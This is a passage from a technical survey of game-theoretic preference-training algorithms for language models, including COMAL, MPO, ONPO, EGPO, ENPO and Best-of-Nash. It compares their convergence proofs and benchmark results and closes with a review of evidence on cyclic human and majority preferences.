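| 1 | 86.9% | 0.2% | 12.9% | 0.854 | 58.6% (C) |
| 3 | 47.9% | 0.03% | 52.1% | 0.645 | 54.8% (C) |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0.470 | 71.4% (B) |
| 8 | 35.6% | 24.0% | 40.4% | 0.045 | 55.6% (A) |
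| 10 | 42.9% | 10.8% | 46.3% | 0.006 | 51.0% (C) |

The policy still circles, but it gets closer to the equilibrium with each game. However, the best rival's win rate against it does not fall every time, and after five games the policy is easier to beat than the original model was. This matters for language models because developers can move the reference only a few times.

The general scheme is much older than preference training. Liu and colleagues trace it to the conceptual prox method, which Nemirovski described in 2004. Related algorithms trained a program that plays the board game Stratego at a high level.

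### What the proofs assume

Liu and colleagues assume that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every answer that the initial model can produce. They call this assumption mild, and it is weaker than the one behind INPO's bound, but it is strong for a language model. Every answer that a Nash policy can give must win exactly half its matches against that policy. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so the assumption requires gibberish to tie with the Nash policy. Without this assumption, the distance still cannot increase, but the proof needs it to show that the limit is a Nash policy.

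Both papers give guarantees when each game is solved only approximately. Liu and colleagues' convergence result allows an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t⁴ in round t. They say MPO's convergence result requires exact solutions, but Wang and colleagues' appendix also treats approximate ones and gives a bound on the duality gap of order 1/√N for N games. However, the MPO proof uses squared Euclidean distance, while MPO's language-model training uses KL.

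In the A-B-C example with a uniform start, Liu and colleagues' theorem allows a KL error of only about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ in the first round. This limit reflects a loose proof more than a real requirement, since their own three-answer test converged with only 25 inner steps per game. They give no convergence rate for the moving-reference algorithm and think one covering all preference functions is unlikely to exist.

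### MPO and COMAL as training programs

In theory, the two methods solve each regularised game in almost the same way. MPO uses magnetic mirror descent (Sokota and colleagues, 2022), in which the reference policy acts as a "magnet". Wang and colleagues note that this is ordinary mirror descent with a step size of η / (1 + ητ), so it is INPO's update with a smaller step. COMAL can use any solver, and its main experiments use INPO.

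The programs differ more. MPO is a reinforcement learning method:

1. The current policy writes one answer to each prompt and the reference policy writes another.
2. A preference model compares them, and its output becomes the reward for the current policy's answer.
3. Several gradient steps raise the expected reward, with one KL penalty for leaving the reference policy and another for leaving the policy from the previous iteration.
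4. After a fixed number of iterations, the current policy replaces the reference policy.

Freezing the opponent saves memory, because one extra model serves as both opponent and reference. But it changes the algorithm in a way that undermines the theory. Against a frozen opponent μ, with exact updates, the policy always has the form

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(s · P(y beats μ)),

where s rises towards 1/τ as training continues. This is a plain multiplicative-weights step of size s. If the program carried out its updates exactly, its sequence of reference policies would therefore move away from a fully mixed Nash policy, just like the sequence that MPO was meant to replace. Wang and colleagues say that the simplification captures the key insight of their theorem, but the theorem needs an opponent that changes along with the policy.

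COMAL keeps this feature:

1. INPO runs for several rounds with a fixed reference policy. In each round, the current policy writes the answers, the oracle judges them and the program minimises the INPO loss.
2. The final policy from these rounds becomes the reference policy.
3. INPO starts again from there, possibly with a different step size and τ.

A developer who already uses INPO only has to add an outer loop. Liu and colleagues also give versions that use the SPPO loss or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

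### The three-answer test

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on a cycle in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. The Nash policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every algorithm started from a policy with probabilities 20%, 50% and 30%, and used η = 0.3 and enough samples to make noise negligible.

Iterative DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave a single answer. In each round it learned to give the current winner, and the new comparisons then favoured the answer that beats that winner. Iterative IPO, which replaces the reference policy after every round, circled outwards. With plentiful samples, it is equivalent to multiplicative weights. SPPO did almost the same as iterative IPO, even though it approximates the normalising sum with a constant.

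With τ = 0.1, INPO converged to the regularised equilibrium. COMAL used the same η and τ but updated the reference policy every 25 steps, and after 5,000 steps its duality gap was below one billionth.

The test confirms the theory, but it also shows that the bias from a fixed reference can be small. Solving the equilibrium equation for INPO's game gives a policy of about 27% a, 28% b and 45% c, which the best rival beats only 52.9% of the time. The starting policy was fairly even, which favours INPO.

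### COMAL on language models

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each iterative method ran for 18 iterations of about 10,000 prompts each, and COMAL updated its reference policy every six iterations. A third experiment used the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations. Liu and colleagues judged the models with the same oracle that supplied the training data, which is the right test of whether an algorithm solves its game but doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

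| COMAL's win rate against | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% | 74.5% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% | 70.6% |
| IPO | 78.4% | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% | 51.3% |

The figures for iterative IPO and INPO use each method's best checkpoint. COMAL's model beat every model it was compared with. This is consistent with a Nash policy, which should not lose to any other policy, but the comparison covered only a few models trained on similar data, and nobody trained a new model specifically to beat COMAL's.

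For the two larger models, the oracle could not produce a cycle. It averaged the predictions of two Bradley-Terry reward models with equal weight, to imitate annotators who disagree. If answer y leads y' by d1 under one reward model and by d2 under the other, the oracle prefers y when σ(d1) + σ(d2) > 1. Because σ(−d2) = 1 − σ(d2), this happens exactly when d1 + d2 > 0. The oracle therefore always prefers the answer with the higher total score, so the majority preferences form a ranking and the top answer is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that a mixture with weights of 60% and 40% can cycle, but they trained with equal weights, so cycles cannot explain COMAL's lead in these two experiments.

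The Llama comparison also used different step-size schedules. COMAL used a step size of 500 for its first six iterations and 10 for the rest, while each baseline kept one step size throughout. With 500, both INPO and iterative IPO got much worse at the seventh iteration. With 10, they remained stable but improved less. Some of COMAL's lead may therefore come from its schedule. The Qwen2.5 runs used 500 for every method, so COMAL's 57.9% win rate over INPO in those runs is better evidence that moving the reference policy helps.

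The Qwen2-1.5B experiment used a pairwise preference model that can represent cycles. COMAL was about even with INPO's best checkpoint, winning 51.3% of comparisons, but at the end of training it won 56.8% against the same INPO run. Both models' win rates against DPO and IPO had fallen since their best checkpoints, INPO's by more.

COMAL's lead mostly disappeared when GPT-4 was the judge. On AlpacaEval, the Llama models scored 53.5% with COMAL, 51.6% with INPO and 50.6% with iterative IPO. On Arena-Hard, iterative IPO led with 43.8%, against 41.3% for COMAL and 41.0% for INPO. Moving the reference did little damage to other abilities. After COMAL training, the Llama model's score rose from 77.0% to 77.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and fell from 79.2% to 77.2% on a coding test.

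### MPO on language models

Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, to give safer answers. They ran three rounds of self-play and scored the results with a separate cost model, which gives safer answers lower scores. On one set of prompts, the average cost fell from 6.37 for the starting model to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the final model beat the starting model 79.5% of the time, lost 9.6% of the time and tied the rest. These percentages are all consistent with a test of only 83 questions.

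A version trained on the same number of prompts against a fixed opponent reached a cost of only −4.18 and won 30.1% of the GPT-4o comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that without self-play a policy overfits to its opponent. In the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, a fixed opponent also produced the weakest model. But the test measured safety, a single dimension that Wang and colleagues chose for its simplicity, so it gives little evidence about cyclic preferences.

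They also tried a variant that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The two versions are equivalent in theory, but the variant's cost fell only to −4.81. Although they used a different penalty weight for the variant, the gap is still a reason not to attribute differences between trained models to the convergence theory.

To test general ability, Wang and colleagues ran four rounds of MPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The average score on six difficult benchmarks rose only from 33.2% to 33.9%. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark built from real user queries, MPO beat PPO and iterative DPO. The reward model for those baselines was about as accurate as MPO's preference model, which makes the comparison fairer. Wang and colleagues report no direct win rates against PPO, DPO or any other self-play method.

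### Proximal-point learning in general

COMAL lets the policy move arbitrarily far from the original model over time. Some developers want the stability of a moving reference without giving up the fixed one. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use both. In round k, each player pays

τ · KL(π, μ) + ρ · KL(π, π_k),

where μ is the original model, π_k is the solution of the previous game and ρ is the weight of the moving penalty. Setting τ = 0 gives COMAL's update with ρ in place of its penalty weight. With τ above zero, the policy converges to the regularised equilibrium π*_τ, so the bias towards μ remains. In return, the method has an explicit rate:

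KL(π*_τ, π_k) ≤ (1 + τ/(2ρ))^(−k) · KL(π*_τ, μ) + an error from solving each game approximately.

A larger ρ makes each game easier to solve but means that more games are needed.

The moving penalty also addresses a gap in the other proofs, which assume that every answer's probability can be adjusted freely. Changing a neural network's weights alters many probabilities at once. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse gradient updates to the weights and find that online IPO is guaranteed to converge only if τ is large enough. With the moving penalty, each inner game has a total weight of τ + ρ, so τ itself can be small. Their conditions hold for a simple table of probabilities and for some restricted classes of network, but nobody has shown that they hold for a language model.

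Nash Prox, the practical version of Tiapkin and colleagues' method, uses a running average of the model's weights as the moving reference. They trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model and used a larger Gemma model, not involved in training, to judge the answers. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons with the starting model, 56.3% with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO, with margins of error of at most 1.7 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. The comparison with online IPO is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in the moving penalty. Online DPO, which is not designed to solve the game, beat online IPO 52.8% of the time. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of the language-model comparison because sampling from its blended policy was too slow.

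## 2025 and 2026: optimistic and extragradient updates

COMAL's ideal update brings self-play closer to the Nash policy because it measures win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. But finding the new policy requires solving a whole game. From 2025, several groups tried to reduce the computation by predicting the next policy and measuring win rates against the prediction.

### Answering the next policy

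Plain multiplicative weights computes each update against the previous round's policy, so each update is slightly out of date. When preferences are cyclic, these delays accumulate and the policy spirals away from equilibrium. The two standard corrections are optimistic and extragradient updates.

An extragradient update takes a trial step and measures every answer's win rate against the trial policy. It then returns to the starting policy and takes the real step using those win rates.

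An optimistic update saves the second set of comparisons. It assumes that win rates will change in the next round by as much as they changed in the last one:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2 · P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1})]).

In the A-B-C example with a uniform start and η = 4, a plain update produces a policy that outputs A 47.6% of the time, B 27.9% and C 24.4%. The KL distance from the Nash policy rises from 0.12 to 0.17. The extragradient method uses this policy only as a trial and computes each response's win rate against it, which is 58.7% for A, 38.3% for B and 46.4% for C. B has a higher win rate than C against the uniform policy but a lower one against the trial policy, because A is more common there. The method then updates the uniform policy with the new win rates. The resulting policy outputs A 48.7% of the time, B 21.5% and C 29.7%, and the distance falls from 0.12 to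 0.09.

| Updates | A | B | C | KL from Nash policy | Best rival's win rate | KL under plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.124 | 60.0% (A) | 0.12 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 5.3% | 44.8% | 0.056 | 53.4% (C) | 0.30 |
| 13 | 42.1% | 15.1% | 42.8% | 0.011 | 51.8% (A) | 0.45 |
| 21 | 34.5% | 14.0% | 51.5% | 0.002 | 51.6% (B) | 1.43 |

The policy still circles the Nash policy, but it spirals inwards. Each of these updates requires two rounds of comparisons. Close to the Nash policy, with the same step size, a plain update increases the policy's distance from it by 24%, an extragradient update reduces that distance by 18%, and optimistic updates eventually reduce it by 40% each.

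This works only if the forecast is reasonably accurate. Near the Nash policy in this example, the extragradient method spirals outwards once η exceeds about 8.2, and the optimistic method once it exceeds about 4.7.

### ONPO: one batch, two policies

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, brought the optimistic update to language models under the name ONPO. Several of them had also developed INPO. ONPO keeps two policies:

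π_t(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_{t−1}))

π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)).

The auxiliary policy π' accumulates the win rates observed so far. The policy that generates answers, π, takes one more step from π', using the last round's win rates as an estimate of this round's. Eliminating π' from the two formulas gives the single optimistic update above.

The gain shows up in the regret. For optimistic mirror descent, regret against a fixed rival π' is at most

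KL(π', π_1) / η + η · Σ (change in win rates)² − (1/(4η)) · Σ (change in policy)².

Here each change is measured from one round to the next. In self-play, the win rates change only because the policy does, and never by more than the policy changes. For η up to 1/2, the third term therefore cancels the second, apart from a small contribution from the first round. The total regret then stops growing with T, and the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. For three answers, a few hundred rounds guarantee that no rival beats the average policy more than 51% of the time, compared with about 5,500 rounds for plain multiplicative weights. For answers of 100 tokens, the number of rounds drops from nearly six million to about 235,000.

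ONPO plays the original game, without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty would add terms to the regret that the cancellation can't remove. Zhang and colleagues argue that staying near the previous policy already provides the stability the penalty is meant to give. SPPO's decline in Tang and colleagues' nine-round run is a reason to doubt this.

The practical loss uses INPO's trick of single verdicts. The program samples pairs from π_t, collects verdicts, and minimises

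[ log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − log(π'_t(y_w) / π'_t(y_l)) − η/2 ]².

The policy that minimises this loss becomes π'_{t+1}. The program then minimises the same loss again on the same verdicts, with π'_{t+1} in place of π'_t, to get π_{t+1}. Each round therefore trains the model twice but needs no more judge calls than a round of INPO.

In the experiments, an eight-billion-parameter preference model judged eight answers per prompt in INPO's knockout format. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

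| Method | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

Zhang and colleagues say that these results align with the better bound, but the connection is loose. The theorem requires a step size of at most 1/2 and covers the average policy. The experiments used a step size of 100, ran for three rounds on Mistral and five on Llama, and kept the last policy.

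Part of ONPO's lead could also come from extra training. If win rates hardly change over three rounds, ONPO's final policy has taken four steps in the same direction, while plain mirror descent has taken three. On Mistral, ONPO stayed above the baselines' scores at every step size tried between 67 and 200, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### EGPO: a trial step in the regularised game

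Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, wanted a guarantee for the final policy. They applied the extragradient idea to the regularised game, simplifying an algorithm that Cen and colleagues had published in 2021. Both half-steps start from the same blend of the current and reference policies:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))

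π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_{t+1/2})).

The first line is INPO's update, used here only as the trial step. With exact win rates, the KL distance from the regularised equilibrium after T updates is at most (1 − ητ)^T times the starting distance (linear convergence). The trial step removes the error term that limits Nash-MD's rate to 1/T.

The largest permitted step size is 1 / (τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers. With three answers, the distance falls by 1.4% per update when τ = 0.1, and it falls by 0.14% when τ = 0.01. Liu and colleagues' theorem for ordinary mirror descent gives about 1% and 0.01% respectively, so the extragradient step helps most when the penalty is weak.

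The limit on the step size makes the theorem useless in practice for a language model. With e^1176 possible answers, the permitted step size is about e^−1177, which is too small to change the distance measurably in any feasible amount of training. The A-B-C run above converged with a step size of 4, so the limit may be needed more for the proof than for the method.

Sampling also adds a constant to the bound. If each estimated win rate contains independent, thin-tailed noise with variance bounded by σ², the constant is 4σ² · log(3N) / τ. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the noise doesn't change the rate of convergence. But with three answers, τ = 0.1 and one verdict per answer, the constant is about 22, and reducing it to 0.01 would require about 2,200 verdicts per answer in each half-step.

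EGPO can also approximate the equilibrium of the original game. The developer picks a target duality gap ε, sets τ = ε / (4 log N) and uses a uniform reference policy. For a fixed number of answers, the final policy reaches this gap in a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε. But a uniform reference policy gives every string of tokens the same probability, so no developer could start from one.

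### EGPO's loss and experiments

Most of the earlier methods define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss, and a program that takes a few gradient steps never quite reaches it. EGPO needs only one gradient step per half-step. The program draws two answers, y and y', and an opponent's answer, y''. The oracle compares each of the first two with y'', giving verdicts I(y, y'') and I(y', y'') of 1 or 0, and the loss is

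[ log(π(y) / π(y')) − log(μ(y) / μ(y')) − (I(y, y'') − I(y', y'')) / τ ]².

This is a form of the IPO loss. The answer y'' is sampled from π_t in the first half-step and from π_{t+1/2} in the second, but both steps start from the weights of π_t. If the policy is a table with one adjustable number per answer, and y and y' are drawn uniformly from all possible answers, the expected gradient step is exactly the EGPO update.

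Neither condition holds for a language model, and responses drawn uniformly at random would be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sample y and y' from the current model, using a high temperature to make its choices more random and allowing only the ten most likely tokens at each position.

On small artificial games with exact win rates, EGPO's duality gap fell exponentially. Its lead was largest with the weakest penalty, τ = 0.01. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well.

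For the language-model test, the group trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to judge pairs of answers and treated its preferences as the ground truth. They trained a second copy on safety-related prompts for ten epochs with each method and kept the two checkpoints that did best against the reference policy. The table gives each method's better score against the reference and the range of its scores over the four pairings with EGPO's checkpoints.

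| Method | Wins against reference policy | EGPO's wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, as a single gradient step | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Online mirror descent | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD, from a public library | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO does best in every comparison, but its lead over MPO is small. The test is also lenient, because the same model supplies both the training signal and the final judgements. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that each EGPO update takes two iterations.

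They also claim that the judge's preferences are non-transitive, because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy. But these results don't form a cycle, since MPO beats both Nash-MD and the reference policy, and Nash-MD beats the reference policy.

### Linear convergence without a penalty

ONPO's theorem does not cover the final policy, and EGPO's covers it only with a penalty or a preset target. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (December 2025), Chen, Zhou and colleagues closed part of this gap. They studied optimistic multiplicative weights, whose exact update is the same as ONPO's. If some Nash policy gives every answer a positive probability and the step size is below 1, the final policy converges linearly to a Nash policy of the original game after a burn-in period.

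The burn-in comes from answers whose probability under the policy has become very low. Suppose the policy has settled into a balance among a few popular answers, and a rare answer would beat that mixture. The rare answer's probability then grows exponentially, but from a tiny base, so the number of rounds it takes to return is roughly the logarithm of one over its starting probability, divided by the product of η and its winning margin.

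In 2020, Wei and colleagues proved linear convergence for games with a unique equilibrium, but with very poor constants. Their rate contains the factor exp(−3 log N / p), where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium policy. Chen and colleagues replace this factor with p³. In the A-B-C example p is 1/8, so the factor improves from about 4 × 10⁻¹² to 0.002. For a language model, the new factor is still far too small to be useful, because p cannot exceed one over the number of answers.

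The condition on the equilibrium is more restrictive. As in COMAL's proof, every answer, even gibberish, must win exactly half the time against the Nash policy. This excludes every prompt with a Condorcet winner, since the winner beats the other answers outright. Cyclic preferences don't guarantee the condition either. With an even number of answers, it holds only if the preference probabilities satisfy a special equation. Adding a fourth answer to the A-B-C example breaks the condition unless the new answer ties exactly with the mixture of the other three. Chen and colleagues constructed most of their test games to meet the condition, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not cover every preference function. They also cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that the final policy of this algorithm and many like it can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two options per player.

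The tests used games with 10 or 100 options instead of a language model because computing resources were limited. When the policy was a table of 10 probabilities, the duality gap fell linearly in every game. For the penalised methods, the gap stopped falling at a level set by τ.

ONPO, SPPO and MPO failed to converge at all. Each has to minimise a loss in every round, and Chen and colleagues gave them ten gradient steps to do so. ONPO's exact update is the one that succeeded, so its failure here must come from the unfinished minimisation or the settings. These failures are the most useful result for practitioners, because language-model training also stops well short of the minimum in each round.

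### Speed and distance from a scalar score

These bounds depend on the number of answers, the penalty or the rarest answer, but barely on whether the preferences cycle. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) show how the speed depends on the preferences themselves. Suppose we approximate the margin P(y beats y') − 1/2 by a difference of two scores, f(y) − f(y'). Let d be the largest error over all pairs when the scores are chosen to make that error as small as possible. In the A-B-C example, d is 0.267, which is also the error that INPO's least-squares fit leaves on each pair.

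Their algorithm for the regularised game also uses a lookahead step. In each round it computes the opponent's best reply to the current policy, then updates the policy against that reply. If ητ is at most (τ/d)², each round divides the KL distance from the equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ. With τ = 0.1, the distance in the example falls by 12% per round. Older bounds use the largest margin, here 0.4, in place of d and would give 6%.

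When τ is larger than d, the policy can converge without being kept near its predecessor. This is consistent with the INPO example, where the greedy updates kept circling at τ = 0.1 but are guaranteed to converge when τ is above 0.267.

A large d does not always mean a cycle. The earlier Bradley-Terry chain, with odds of 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 36 to 1, fits a scalar reward perfectly, but its d is 0.076 because win rates level off near 100% while score differences keep growing.

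Koriyama and Liang also show that when d is small compared with τ, the first greedy round gives the scalar-reward policy whose reward is an answer's average margin against the reference policy. The second round adds the main correction for cycles, and later rounds change only smaller terms. They conclude that, in practice, two rounds may capture most of the benefit. But the game is also easiest to solve when its solution differs least from ordinary RLHF.

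The paper's own method replaces the game with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next answer depends only on the current one. From answer y', the chain moves to y with probability proportional to μ(y) · exp((P(y beats y') − 1/2) / τ), and the trained model is the distribution on which the chain settles. When preferences are cyclic, a user can follow the cycle to reach a favourite answer sooner. In Condorcet's three-group example, a user who keeps drawing from the Nash policy needs three answers on average to get a favourite, compared with two for a user who moves each time to the answer that most people prefer to the current one.

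### ENPO: answers that nobody samples

Most of the analyses so far assume that the program can look up any win rate, but in training it learns only about answers that some policy has produced. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this limitation can make learning extremely slow. In a game they construct, INPO with a fixed number of samples per round makes no real progress until it has drawn on the order of e^(1/(4τ)) samples. That is about 12 samples at τ = 0.1, 70 billion at τ = 0.01, and 10⁶⁴ at τ = 0.0017, the value used in INPO's own experiments.

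When τ is small, a good answer can have a large probability in the regularised equilibrium even though the reference policy almost never gives it. A program that samples only from its current policy may never generate that answer.

ENPO adds a second policy, the explorer, whose job is to produce informative answers. Each round has three parts:

1. The program samples pairs with one answer from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates the win rate of every answer collected so far against the current policy.
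2. The new policy minimises an INPO-like loss plus a term that rewards it for keeping its predecessor's recent answers likely.
3. The new explorer is the policy on whose answers the new policy and some alternative could still disagree most, relative to how far the existing data limit their disagreement.

The resulting regret, which is the sum of the duality gaps, grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors and a measure of how hard the game is to explore. The bound no longer includes the factor e^(1/τ). A variant that can solve whole games exactly reduces the regret to log T.

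The drawback is the amount of data needed. In round t the program compares about t² answers with t opponents each, so 100 rounds take about 26 million comparisons. Nan and colleagues did not try to reduce this number. The third part is also intractable for a language model, so their practical version, DENPO, approximates the explorer without a separate search.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and repeated every run three times, which few papers in this field do. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest of four step sizes.

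| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| INPO | 133 | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO | 1,067 | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | 133 | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the smaller step size, DENPO has no advantage over INPO. Its best result beats INPO's by two points on AlpacaEval, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. INPO did best at the smallest step size in the sweep, so a still smaller one might have narrowed the gap. The table does show that DENPO still works at large step sizes where INPO fails. The term that keeps the policy near its predecessor could explain this on its own, without exploration. The training judgements came from a scalar reward model, so they contained no cycles.

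### Solving the game at answering time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) introduces Best-of-Nash, which doesn't change the model's weights and so also works with models available only through an API. For each prompt, the method samples N answers from the model and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then uses linear programming to find the Nash policy of the small game these comparisons define, and samples the reply from that policy. Best-of-N also samples N answers, but it returns the one with the highest reward.

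In the A-B-C example, the method still answers A 3/8 of the time when the sample is A, A, A, B and C, because the three copies share A's probability. If the sample has no B, the method always answers C.

A second version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces linear programming with ONPO's optimistic update. The theory applies almost as written. The program has all N² win rates, so it can compute each update exactly, and it can return the average policy because each policy is a list of N numbers.

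The remaining errors come from the preference model and the sampling. Let e be the preference model's typical error (the root mean square over pairs of sampled answers), and let C be one over the probability of the rarest possible answer. Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3eC if N is at least 4C · log(2/e). With three equally likely answers and an error of two percentage points, 56 samples guarantee that no rival wins more than 59% of the time. For long texts, C is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

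They report that both versions clearly improve on the base model on three data sets and match a fine-tuned model on one of them, Reddit post summarisation. The extra computation recurs with every request, and sixteen samples need 120 comparisons before the user sees a reply.

### The algorithms side by side

In the table, T is the number of rounds, and "linear" means that the distance falls by at least a fixed fraction per round. The rates omit constants, which often matter more than the rate for language models. Published comparisons also differ on MPO. Zhou and colleagues list it as reaching the original equilibrium but give no rate, while Chen and colleagues give a rate of 1/√T, which is consistent with the bound in MPO's own appendix.

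| Method | Game solved | Policy that converges | Rate in theory | Comparisons per prompt in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | 1/T | 1 |
| SPO | Original | Average | 1/√T | k(k − 1)/2 for k answers |
| DNO | Original | Average | 1/√T | One joint scoring of six answers |
| SPPO | Original | Average | 1/√T | 10 for five answers |
| RSPO | Regularised | Last | Convergence proved | As SPPO |
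| INPO | Regularised | Last | 1/T | 1 in theory, 11 in the experiments |
| MPO | Original | Last | 1/√T, counting games solved | 1 |
| COMAL | Original | Last, if a full-support Nash policy exists | None known | As INPO |
| ONPO | Original | Average | 1/T | As INPO |
| EGPO | Regularised | Last | Linear | At least 4 |
| EGPO with τ set for a target gap | Original | Last | 1/T | At least 4 |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last, if a full-support Nash policy exists | Linear after burn-in | Tested on small games only |
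| Koriyama and Liang's mirror descent | Regularised | Last | Linear, faster when d is small | Assumes exact win rates |
| ENPO | Regularised | Average or best | 1/√T | About t³ in round t, over all prompts |
| Best-of-Nash | Original, among N samples | Solved directly | – | N(N − 1)/2 per request |
| Nash Mirror Descent | Original, among N samples | Average | 1/T | N(N − 1)/2 per request |

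## 2025 and 2026: measuring how often preferences form cycles

These algorithms were designed for cyclic preferences, so their value depends partly on how often cycles occur. "Intransitive preference" can mean four different things. One person may choose inconsistently. A group of consistent people who disagree may form a majority cycle. A language-model judge may have cyclic preferences. Or a cycle may appear only because verdicts are noisy or depend on which answer the judge reads first. The preference function looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. For example, collecting more verdicts will remove a cycle caused by noise but will only confirm a majority cycle.

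### One person's choices

The classic evidence for cyclic preferences in individuals is Tversky's 1969 experiment with five gambles. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Some participants ignored the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize. But between the first and last gambles, the odds differed enough that they chose the safer last gamble, completing a cycle. Tversky had picked these participants because they seemed prone to the pattern in an earlier session, so his experiment shows that such cycles can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

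Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed even this in 2011. Tversky showed each pair of gambles many times and counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. This amounts to a majority vote among one person's choices on different occasions, which can cycle just as a vote among different people can. Someone who switches equally often between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, even though their ranking is consistent at every moment.

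Their test uses the limit that applies to Condorcet's voters. No matter how a person mixes rankings, the three percentages around a loop cannot sum to more than 200. The person who switches between three rankings reaches exactly 200, so they pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues found that most of the data they examined, including Tversky's, were compatible with such a mixture. Repeated choices that look cyclic are therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences, though the finding doesn't rule out that some people have them.

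### When a majority must cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind COMAL, assume in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that every person has a consistent ranking, and ask when the majority does too. They prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. The reward model only has to give a higher score, by any margin, to whichever answer the majority prefers. Without ties or cycles, the majority's preferences form a ranking, so any scores in that order will work.

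They also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Researchers therefore need to check only triples.

With three answers, cycles are fairly rare. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, their majority preferences cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues instead chose the population shares of the six rankings at random, and about 6% of those populations had a cycle. More answers create more triples that could form a cycle, from 10 triples with five answers to 161,700 with 100. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that for any panel of at least three people with random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

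Random rankings imply that no answer is better than any other. A second theorem drops this assumption and uses the Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight. A person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers, each with probability proportional to its weight. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a person ranks A first with probability 4/7. Cycles still become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if the number of people is fixed and the weights stay within fixed limits. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences.

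That conclusion doesn't follow for the population as a whole. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers y to y' with probability λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(y')), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score. So if the weights differ, the population's majority preferences contain no cycles, and a scalar reward represents them perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three people produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and a large enough panel almost never does. As the number of answers grows, more of them have nearly equal weights, and a panel of fixed size puts some of those in the wrong order.

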